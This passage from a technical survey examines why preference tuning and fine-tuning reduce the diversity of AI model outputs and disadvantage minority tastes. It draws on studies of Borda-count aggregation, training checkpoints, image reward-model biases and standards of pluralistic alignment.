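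Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, which in this example is the rater's group. They show that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others. In the example, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. These differences are modest, but tuning with β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, yields 93% A, 6% C and 0.4% B, even though B is the favourite of 40% of raters.

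Preference tuning favours majority tastes because comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings, so a strong preference may count no more than a slight one. They give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Tuning on their comparisons would remove the information, which would benefit the majority slightly and greatly harm the students who need it.

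A better method of learning from the same comparisons would not reliably fix this. Suppose both groups had scored C at 1 instead of 7. Every comparison would come out the same, but C's mean score would be 1 and A would have the highest mean. A learning method receives the same data in both cases, so it must produce the same ranking, which will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases are unavoidable whenever comparisons are the only data. They also identify conditions under which comparisons and mean scores agree, roughly that people's scores scatter around the mean in the same way for every answer. The example doesn't meet this condition because people are divided over A and B but unanimous about C.

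The hidden context can also be the criterion raters used. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in about 4% of cases, compared with 25% for a model trained on both kinds of comparison. To detect such mixtures, the researchers had reward models predict a range of scores for each answer and calculated how much of the total variation in scores the answers explained. In one version of the method, the figure was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined.

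The Borda result does not always favour the majority's answer. If we add a fourth answer, D, a compromise slightly worse than C that everyone scores at 6, C beats it every time, and C's average win rate rises to 67%. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, so C becomes the top answer, although 60% of people prefer A to C. The reward model's top answer therefore depends on which alternatives raters see. In practice, raters compare answers that a model has written, so they don't see all pairs equally often, and the theorem holds only approximately.

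Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40% pretended to prefer C to B, C would win 70% of its comparisons and become the top answer, and these raters would get an answer worth 7 to them instead of 0.

### The limits of a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look at the same problem from the minority's side. A reward model that fits the pooled comparisons reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. With two groups, the distance between this average and a group's own preferences is

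(1 − group's share) × distance between the groups

The reward is therefore off by 90% of the disagreement between the groups for a group with 10% of the raters, and by only 10% for a group with 90%. Chakraborty and colleagues prove lower bounds on this error and on what a group loses when a model maximises that reward. Both bounds rise as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

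One experiment mixed preferences from two simulated groups of users and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model was right about 67% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 simulated the users by following instructions about what to prefer, and real people's tastes are probably less sharply divided.

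Another experiment shows that a minority can lose out even when its preferences conflict little with the majority's. Chakraborty and colleagues tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue film reviews. In 80% of the comparisons the more positive text won, and in the other 20% the shorter one did. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but the tuned model wrote very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted.

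The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result applies to a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer. If a user says in the prompt that they like short replies, a single reward model can in principle learn to favour brevity for that prompt. The loss falls on people whose tastes the model cannot infer from the prompt, including anyone who does not think to state them.

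### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Mechanism | Where it moves the outputs |
|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Toward the base model's most predictable wording |
| Lopsided starting model | Toward the starting model's commonest answer |
| Small β | Toward the answer with the highest reward, often the majority's favourite |
| Pooled comparisons | Usually toward the majority's favourite, sometimes toward a compromise |
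| Averaged scores | Toward a compromise, where one exists |

Only averaging scores reliably favours a blend, and even then it can only choose a blend that somebody has written and people have rated. The other mechanisms all favour particular existing answers. They are easiest to distinguish on prompts where the commonest answer is not the most popular one. For short answers, investigators could ask a sample of people which answer they want, let s(y) be the share who want answer y, and fit

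log π_tuned(y) = g · log π_start(y) + k · log s(y) + constant

If the reward is exact, the optimum has g = 1 and k = 1/β. A k well above 1 would indicate that tuning has exaggerated people's preferences. Typicality bias would raise g above 1 if the starting model also predicts what raters find familiar. A model that matched the population would have g = 0 and k = 1, which the standard objective cannot produce because it keeps g at 1 or higher. The shares should come from asking people what they want, not from their ratings of finished text, which could already reflect typicality bias.

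A simpler check is to compare answers that the reward model scores equally. If the tuned model's proportions among them are more lopsided than the starting model's, neither a small β nor typicality bias explains the change, since both work through the reward. The cause would then be the training process or the model's limited flexibility.

Rhyming rose from about 10% in Llama 3.1's base version to about 60% in its tuned version. Typicality bias alone would probably have made rhyme rarer, since squaring the probabilities turns a 10/90 split into about 1/99. A modest preference for rhyme is a better explanation. Going from 10 to 60% multiplies the odds by 13.5, which at β = 0.1 takes a reward difference of only 0.26, and raters would produce that difference by choosing the rhyming version 56% of the time. Rhyming examples in supervised fine-tuning could have had the same effect, and these figures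 alone cannot distinguish the two causes.

Investigators could test for the effect of aggregation by collecting each rater's scores and finding prompts where the answer with the highest mean score differs from the one that wins the most comparisons, as C and A do above. They would then train one reward model on the scores and another on the same raters' comparisons, and use each to tune a copy of the same model. If the copies settled on different answers, the method of combining preferences would be responsible.

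## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

To find out whether supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning made Llama 3.1 rhyme more, researchers would need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between training stages. Most companies keep these private, but the developers of the open models OLMo and Tülu publish them. Researchers give every checkpoint the same prompts, draw the same number of answers with the same sampling settings, and attribute any drop in variety from one checkpoint to the next to the training stage between them.

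### What can spoil the comparison

Tuned models are trained with a chat template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. These markers are rare in base models' training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work by Yun and colleagues in which the template itself reduced variety. If only the tuned model is given the template, the template's effect will look like an effect of tuning. Running the tuned model both with and without the template separates the two effects.

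Measured variety also depends on answer length. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 50 questions from a tuned model, Qwen3-14B, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. All ten answers fell into one group for 32% of the questions when answers were limited to 40 tokens, but for only 8% when the limit was 200 tokens.

The third problem is that base models often wander off the subject or make mistakes, and wrong answers differ from one another more than right ones do. A tuned model that stops making mistakes will lose variety that nobody wanted, so researchers should also compare the models' variety on correct answers alone.

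A comparison between checkpoints may be unfair even when the sampling settings are identical. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0, so that model's outputs were probably less varied than they would be in normal use.

### Common parts first

Pretraining can favour typical examples before anyone has rated an answer. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on artificial strings whose probabilities they knew exactly. Each string begins as one of six symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, and the replacement is repeated for every new symbol until there are 16 symbols after four rounds. Every symbol has four possible replacements, so about 6.4 billion strings are possible. The researchers made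 some replacements at one level much more common than others, then trained models on 20,000 distinct strings.

The researchers found that the first training strings to reappear in the output were those made of common parts. Duplicates can't explain this, because there were none. One theory predicts the opposite, that a model will memorise oddities first because they cause most of its remaining errors.

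The models began to copy parts of strings before they copied whole ones. Some overlap with the training data is inevitable, so the researchers estimated the excess:

λ = (s − f) / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of all valid parts that occur in the training data, and s is the share of generated parts that do. If f is 25% and s is 40%, λ is 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of its parts from the training data and drew the rest evenly from all valid parts.

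As copying increased, the models produced the most common parts too often and the rare ones too seldom. Developers usually guard against memorisation with early stopping, which ends training when the error on unseen data starts to rise. In these experiments that error generally rose before the common parts came to dominate the output, so stopping promptly avoided most of the problem, but stopping slightly late did not. A developer who saves checkpoints infrequently could easily miss the right moment.

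Models trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities also went through a phase of producing faces with unusually common features, and this phase lasted longer in a smaller model. The researchers leave open whether language models that predict the next token behave the same way. Large language models are also usually trained on most of their text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it.

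### Too narrow or too spread out

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether learning from limited data always makes a language model too narrow. They invented two languages with known probabilities and trained small GPT models on samples of 100 different sizes. They trained 100 models at each size, or 10,000 per language, and compared how often two tokens drawn in the same context would match:

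R = chance of a match in the model / chance of a match in the language

A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too spread out. In the first language, where the models started from random settings, they were too spread out with the smallest samples but too narrow with most of the others. In the second language, where the models had already learned to favour common tokens, they were too narrow even with the smallest samples.

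If p_i is the true probability of token i, q_i a fitted model's probability and b_i the average error over many fitted models, the average excess in matches is

E[Σ q_i²] − Σ p_i² = Σ Var(q_i) + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i

The first two terms can't be negative. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but half the models learn a 60/40 split and the other half learn 40/60. The models are right on average, yet two draws from any one of them match 52% of the time instead of 50%. The last term is negative when models underestimate the probability of common tokens. If the true split is 80/20 and a model has learned 60/40, its draws match 52% of the time instead of 68%. A model can therefore be too varied when it is barely trained and too narrow when it is partly trained.

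Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. A model that predicts a population's answers almost perfectly must therefore have nearly the right variety. But the guarantee is weak when people's answers are very diverse. If the population's effective number is 20 and the divergence is 0.01, the model's effective number could still be as low as 6.7.

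### What fine-tuning reveals and what it adds

A base model may already favour certain answers, but this shows only once it answers questions directly. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they tested or used the comparisons they expected for them. The model still developed a clear favourite for four of the five topics. They also report that untuned base models converge on preferred answers under some prompts.

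Further runs added one new metaphor per topic. When this was the comparison the model already used most, it appeared in 48 to 92% of answers. When it was the model's sixth most common comparison, it appeared in 1 to 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify favourites but not introduce them, which is too strong given their own results. Fine-tuning did eventually establish an implausible metaphor about time when the data contained five to seven copies of it. Repetition in the tuning data may also explain the recurring lighthouse keepers, which, according to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune one open model.

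Word frequency alone doesn't explain the favourites either. *Potato* is more frequent in ordinary text than *carrot*, but Parikh found that models asked for a vegetable named the potato in only 4 of 828 answers. If the models' answers were chosen in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have an average share of 12%, compared with the observed 63%. The pretraining data could still be the cause, since a word's overall frequency is a poor guide to how often people give it as an example of a vegetable.

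More fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's output. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models of different sizes write stories and measured the variety of features such as genre and location. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In the researchers' own training runs, variety fell as they added fine-tuning examples.

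Skobelev and colleagues seem to report the reverse. They further fine-tuned four already tuned models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Three of the models began with median ratios R between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers were much too alike. After about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the correct value on every survey. The fourth model had started close to 1, but its answers first became more alike, with R reaching 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered.

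The two results are compatible if fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its fine-tuning data. Survey answers come from thousands of people who disagree, while the usual instruction data contain a much narrower range of replies. But human data do not guarantee every kind of variety. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on people's feedback on essays increased the variety of teaching approaches, but the model still used fewer distinct words than people and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often.

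### Which stage loses the most

Early work blamed preference tuning. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues published a study comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. According to Skobelev and colleagues' account of the study, RLHF reduced variety when models wrote summaries, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference when they followed general instructions.

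Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether tuned models could simulate a varied population. For each model, they simulated 150 people and asked each one twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. If the simulated people are alike, two answers from the same person will differ about as much as answers from two different people. Among real people, answers from two different people differ more. The researchers' score for this gap was 15.82 for real people and much lower for every model.

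*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025) used colour tests and questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and estimated whether the answers to these questions came from more than one underlying concept. It reports that preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that tuning, though Gemma was an exception in some of the colour tests. Adding irrelevant or scrambled text to the prompt increased diversity more than adding a description of a person did.

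The five pairs of models are imperfect evidence about which training stage reduces variety. Llama 2's chat version had gone through both kinds of tuning, but it was compared with a base model. Zephyr was compared with Mistral-Instruct but built from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral. The differences within these two pairs may therefore come partly from supervised fine-tuning.

Liu compared Zephyr with the checkpoints it was trained from, using 200 questions and ten answers to each. The average number of groups of answers per question fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO. Liu attributes the loss to DPO because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5% to 4%, but that is an increase of only five questions, from three to eight. The two stages reduced the average number of groups by about the same amount. In Tülu 3, the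 average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after the later stages.

Karouzos and colleagues were better able to separate the effects of the training method from those of the data. They followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all trained from the same base model, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version was trained on 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, and the Instruct version on data from a broader mixture of sources. The RL-Zero version skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

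| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, so the −38 is the net result of a fall and a partial recovery. Variety fell to 38% of the base model's during Think's fine-tuning, then rose to 62% when training continued on the broader data. The same method therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. DPO then lowered Instruct's variety by 23 points, to 39%, but had less effect on Think, which had little variety left to lose.

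RL-Zero was more varied but less accurate, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost was therefore in wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 57 to 64% on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one of the two programming tests.

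Other comparisons mostly point to supervised fine-tuning as the stage at which the most variety is lost. Parikh found that models in three training pipelines moved most toward their shared one-word answers at this stage and changed little afterwards. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that variety in story writing fell most at this stage in one pipeline, but that each stage's effect varied with the training recipe and the model's size. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) matched answers for length and found that variety fell at every stage in OLMo 2. Karouzos and colleagues cite a storytelling study by Peeperkorn and co-workers in which DPO caused the steepest drop.

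Fortier and colleagues found high similarity after supervised fine-tuning and only modest increases later, but they left the base models out of that comparison. Most of their average similarity scores were above 0.7, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas also score about 0.7. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much variety supervised fine-tuning removed.

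### Several views in one answer

Answers can become less varied without users seeing fewer views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning removes poor answers and combines the useful content of several others into one. In their terms, the model moves from distributional pluralism (different views in different answers) to Overton pluralism (a range of views within one answer).

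One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.36 in the chat version, but the chat answers were 11 times as long. Most base answers took one side, while the chat version much more often presented both. When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer as unhelpful.

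This is good evidence that similarity scores exaggerate the loss on such questions, but weaker evidence that rare views survive. The researchers drew only five base answers per question, at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare answers rarer. Even without that effect, a view present in 5% of answers would have only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five. GPT-4 is also a tuned model and may undervalue unusual content. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and English questions, and that their analysis does not cover views missing from the base model.

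*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures for a direct test. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model sets out, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. If people hold five views and an answer gives four of them plus one that nobody holds, both are 80%. Comparing a single tuned answer with a pool of base answers on these measures would show whether tuning had gathered the views into one answer or dropped some. Average coverage could still hide the loss of a particular view, such as the demand to delete drone data, which people raised more often than the models did.

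The argument also depends on the task. An answer about a disputed fact can present both sides, but a one-word answer can't, and a short story usually has one plot. In the Olmo 3 study, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judging model preferred the tuned stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so quality improved, but nothing suggests that each tuned story combined the plots of several base-model stories.

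### Reading the pattern

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The base model repeats the favourites in its training text | Pretraining data | Count the answers in comparable passages |
| The base model is narrower than its training text | Too little data, or training for too long | Compare earlier checkpoints |
| One checkpoint is varied at temperature 1 but narrow in normal use | Sampling | Restore the settings one at a time |
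| Variety falls at supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data, or favourites already in the base model | Fine-tune again on broader data, and prompt the base model with neutral examples |
| Variety falls only after preference tuning | Raters' preferences or the training objective | Repeat the tuning with a larger β or different comparisons |
| Variety falls overall but not among correct answers | Removal of errors | Have people check the rejected answers |
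| Answers become alike but each contains more views | Gathering of views | Measure coverage of each view separately |

Each training stage starts from what the previous one left, so the size of a drop in variety doesn't measure how harmful a stage would be on its own. Researchers could test DPO fairly by applying the same preference comparisons and the same β to a narrow and a broad fine-tuned checkpoint. If both lost the same fraction of their variety, DPO would be the common cause. If only the broad checkpoint narrowed, as happened with Olmo 3, DPO's small effect on the narrow one would show only that fine-tuning had already removed the variety.

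## Testing whether reward models accept unusual tastes

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's output narrows, but not whether the reward model is responsible. Training raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, so a generator may stop producing unusual outputs that it is still able to produce. Suppose a gloomy picture fits a request but scores 0.5 points lower than a pretty picture that ignores it. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model divides the odds of the gloomy picture relative to the pretty one by about 150. Someone who tests only the tuned generator cannot tell whether it never learned to make gloomy pictures or stopped making them because of the reward model.

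Developers also use reward models to filter images and evaluate generators, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), so the same preferences can affect several stages. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a reward model's rank on the standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias, so a high rank is little reassurance that a model is unbiased.

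### Requests for blur and gloom

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, tested both generators and reward models. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and used a language model to rewrite each one to include two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The researchers then used another model, Qwen3-VL, to judge which picture better fitted the rewritten caption.

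The researchers gave the same pairs and rewritten captions to several reward models, leaving out ties. They counted a reward model as right if it gave the higher score to the picture the judging model had chosen. For comparison, they included BLIP and CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a text and were not trained on human preferences. The last column gives the chance that a scorer favors the unusual picture more strongly when that picture is the right answer than when it is the wrong one (50% for a scorer that guesses).

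| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% | 89% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% | 81% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 71% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% | 65% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 71% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 58% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 53% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 39% |

A scorer that always chose the unusual picture would be more accurate than every reward model in the table, because the other statistics that Guo and colleagues report imply that the unusual picture was the right answer in about 90% of pairs or more. HPSv3 chose the ordinary picture in more than half of the pairs, although the caption asked for the unusual one.

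Several of the reward models are built on BLIP or CLIP, so the captions were probably not too complicated for them. BLIP's accuracy should be read with some caution, because its published figures imply a different share of right answers than the other models' figures do. CLIP's result doesn't have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

To check the judging model, 18 people rated 40 images. The model agreed with them 92% of the time when ties were excluded, and 85% when ties counted as choices of the ordinary picture. The check was small, and the researchers had removed images that might upset people, which may have excluded some of the gloomiest ones. The judging model had also rewritten the captions.

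In a second experiment, Google's image generator Nano Banana made pictures expressing happiness, then edited them to express anger, fear or sadness, changing only the emotion. Given a caption that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96%, 79% and 95%.

### Effects on the generators

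DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev, tuned further on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. The judging model chose the unusual picture in 56.0% of Flux Dev's pairs but only 36.3% of DanceFlux's. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore had much less effect: the figure fell from 70.7% to 68.7%, a difference of six pictures. PickScore was also better than HPSv2.1 at recognising the right picture, so how much damage tuning does may depend on the reward model, though two cases are too few to establish this.

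Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste, scored 78.3%. It started from a less heavily tuned version of Flux, so the comparison with DanceFlux is not exact, but the result shows that a preference-tuned generator can still follow unusual requests.

DanceFlux also tidied up existing unusual pictures. When the researchers gave it one of Nano Banana's successful pictures to rework, along with the unusual caption, the picture's HPSv3 score rose by 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for Flux Krea. The researchers could get Flux models to make unusual pictures by steering them away from conventional qualities, which suggests that at least some of the models had kept the ability.

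Reward models can also give real art low scores. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) a score of 1.73, although the caption specified Fauvism, the style of unnatural colour that Matisse helped to found. Typical high-scoring images reach about 15. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the painting scored about 3.5 standard deviations below their average. HPSv3 might score paintings low because they differ from its training images, regardless of their colours. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a generator trained on such scores would learn to avoid the style either way.

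These experiments use requests for unusual images, but they do not show who wants such images. A language model wrote the requests, and the 18 people judged which picture fitted the request, not which they liked. Most people might want a blurred photograph for a ghost story, and a reward model that rejects it would then be wrong for them too, not only for people with unusual tastes.

Other studies tested reward models without asking for anything unusual. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) used the caption "a photo of a face" and found that scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 rose with attractiveness. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its raters' instructions emphasized personal taste less. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusting images to raise their HPS or ImageReward scores turned varied subjects into White ones. *Reward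 Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of demographic groups and found that every model matched much the same groups well or badly. Switching reward models may therefore not help a group that the first one matches badly.

### Answers that people disagree about

The Artificial Hivemind study also collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They correlated the average human rating of each answer with scores from six reward models and from language models acting as judges. Across all 750 answers, the correlation averaged 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. Correlations for individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46.

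The researchers repeated the calculation on the answers people disagreed about most. They measured disagreement in several ways, including the entropy of the 25 ratings and the share of raters who did not give the most common rating.

| Answers included | Reward models (entropy) | Judges (entropy) | Reward models (share outside commonest rating) | Judges (share outside commonest rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
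| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 30 most disputed | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that scores match people's ratings less well where people disagree, and that this finding is consistent across measures of disagreement. For reward models, the result depends on the measure. When disagreement is the share of ratings that differ from the most common one, the correlation stays between 0.32 and 0.38, with no downward trend. When disagreement is measured by entropy, the correlation falls from 0.33 to −0.07, but this drop is uncertain. With 30 answers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.19, so the drop is only about two standard errors.

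### A narrower range of scores

Part of the drop could be a statistical effect of choosing answers with similar average ratings. Entropy is highest when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, which gives an average of 3, so the answers with the highest entropy have averages close to 3. That leaves little variation in the averages for a reward model's scores to track. The other measure restricts the averages less. If nine people rate an answer 5, eight rate it 4 and eight rate it 3, then 64% of them gave a rating other than the most common one, but the average is 4.04.

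The same problem affects a second analysis, in which Jiang and colleagues selected answers of similar quality. If selection reduces the standard deviation of the human averages to a fraction u of its original value, and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, a correlation of r becomes

r' = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

If the averages follow a bell curve, keeping the most tightly packed 40% of answers gives u = 0.30, which lowers a correlation of 0.33 to 0.10. When the researchers selected that share from all the answers together, the reward models' correlation was also 0.10. Under the same assumption, the formula predicts 0.23 for 80% of the answers and 0.16 for 60%, and the observed correlation was 0.18 for both. The narrower range could therefore explain nearly all of the drop.

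When they instead selected similar answers within each query, the correlation for the closest 40% was 0.30, hardly lower than before. This result is also inconclusive, because differences between queries may have kept the overall range wide.

If people like two answers equally on average, an ideal reward model gives them equal scores, and any remaining difference between their human averages is noise. A low correlation among equally good answers is therefore not a fault. It would be more useful to report how far apart the reward model's scores for these answers are, since tuning magnifies those gaps. For disputed answers, researchers could also correlate the average ratings from half of the people with those from the other half. If the two halves agreed much better with each other than with the reward model, the narrow range would not explain the low correlation.

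A reward model's scores could correlate perfectly with average ratings and still fail people with unusual tastes, because the average may not match any one person's ratings. Jiang and colleagues used averages to test whether reward models give equal scores to answers with equal overall approval.

### Length, lists and jargon

A reward model's preferences may not match even the majority's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. For each of five features, including length, list formatting and jargon, they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both answers in a pair were rewritten, the rewriting itself is less likely to explain a difference in score. Three people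 compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

The reward models gave the longer answer a higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured them at about the same rate. A tuned model that turns everything into bullet points may therefore match the majority's taste at the expense of readers who like prose, while padding and jargon suit few readers.

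A liking for longer answers is much more common than the majority votes suggest. The majority preferred the longer answer in 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear winner (33.7%), but the published agreement rate implies that one of the three people dissented in 75 of those pairs. If every dissenter chose the other answer, between 39% and 50% of individual votes went to the longer one. Even so, the reward models favoured length too much.

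The bias could have come from modest patterns in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. People may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers were more expert, but a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

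### A test that keeps raters apart

A tester could start with pairs of outputs that have the same content but differ in one quality, such as a sharp and a blurred version of a photograph. Each pair should appear with two requests, one for each version. A scorer that always chose the blurred picture would then get exactly 50%, instead of the roughly 90% it would have got in the study by Guo and colleagues.

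Raters should say which version fits each request and, separately, which they would want for themselves. The tester should store each answer with a rater ID and ask the same questions again after about a week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring reliability as the share of raters who give the same answer about an item both times. Repeating the questions separates settled tastes from noise, as it did in Hönekopp's repeated ratings of faces.

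The minority has to be the same people across many pairs. If the tester defined it separately for each pair, a reward model's accuracy for the minority would always be 100% minus its accuracy for the majority. The tester could instead use half of the pairs to find people who consistently want the unusual version, then use the other half to measure how often the reward model picks the version each person wants when the request states that preference.

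Suppose that 80% of raters like polished pictures and 20% like rough ones. Three imaginary reward models might score as follows:

| Reward model | Majority raters | Minority raters | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours polish | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Follows unusual requests poorly | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Follows both kinds of request | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The overall figures differ by only ten points, but the figures for the minority range from 0 to 90%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar gap in classifiers of hateful and offensive posts. They were 69 to 70% accurate overall, but about 80% accurate on posts that raters agreed about and 55 to 58% accurate on disputed ones. A classifier with a separate output for each rater was the least accurate on disputed posts, so individual labels reveal the problem but don't necessarily solve it.

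Few existing datasets are suitable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) explains that HelpSteer2 publishes only combined scores and that no two people rate the same item in PRISM. MultiPref keeps individual labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons, but the two experts disagreed about half the time, so there is often no expert majority. Most testers will need to collect their own ratings. One hundred pairs are just enough to distinguish 40% accuracy from guessing, because the standard error near 50% is about five percentage points.

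The tester should also give the unusual requests to the generator from before preference tuning, draw perhaps 16 outputs for each, and have people mark the outputs that fit the request. If the reward model scores these below outputs that ignore the request, tuning on its scores will tend to remove them. If it scores them higher and the tuned generator still fails to produce them, the tester should look for the cause elsewhere in the training.

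## Deciding what fair representation of minority views requires

Suppose a tester finds that a model never gives an opinion that 15% of people hold. Whether this is a fault depends on the standard the tester applies. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the three standards that much later work has adopted: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

### Three standards for one question

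Suppose we ask a population how a parent should divide an inheritance among grown-up children. Equal shares are favored by 55%, while 30% would give more to the poorest child and 15% would give more to the child who looked after the parent.

Overton pluralism requires an answer to set out every reasonable view and no unreasonable ones. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Testers can score an answer on coverage, the share of reasonable views it includes, and validity, the share of its views that are reasonable. A model that only recommends equal shares has a validity of 100% but a coverage of one third. The score depends on how much support a view needs to count as reasonable. If the threshold is 20%, the carer's claim is excluded, and an answer that never mentions it can get full marks.

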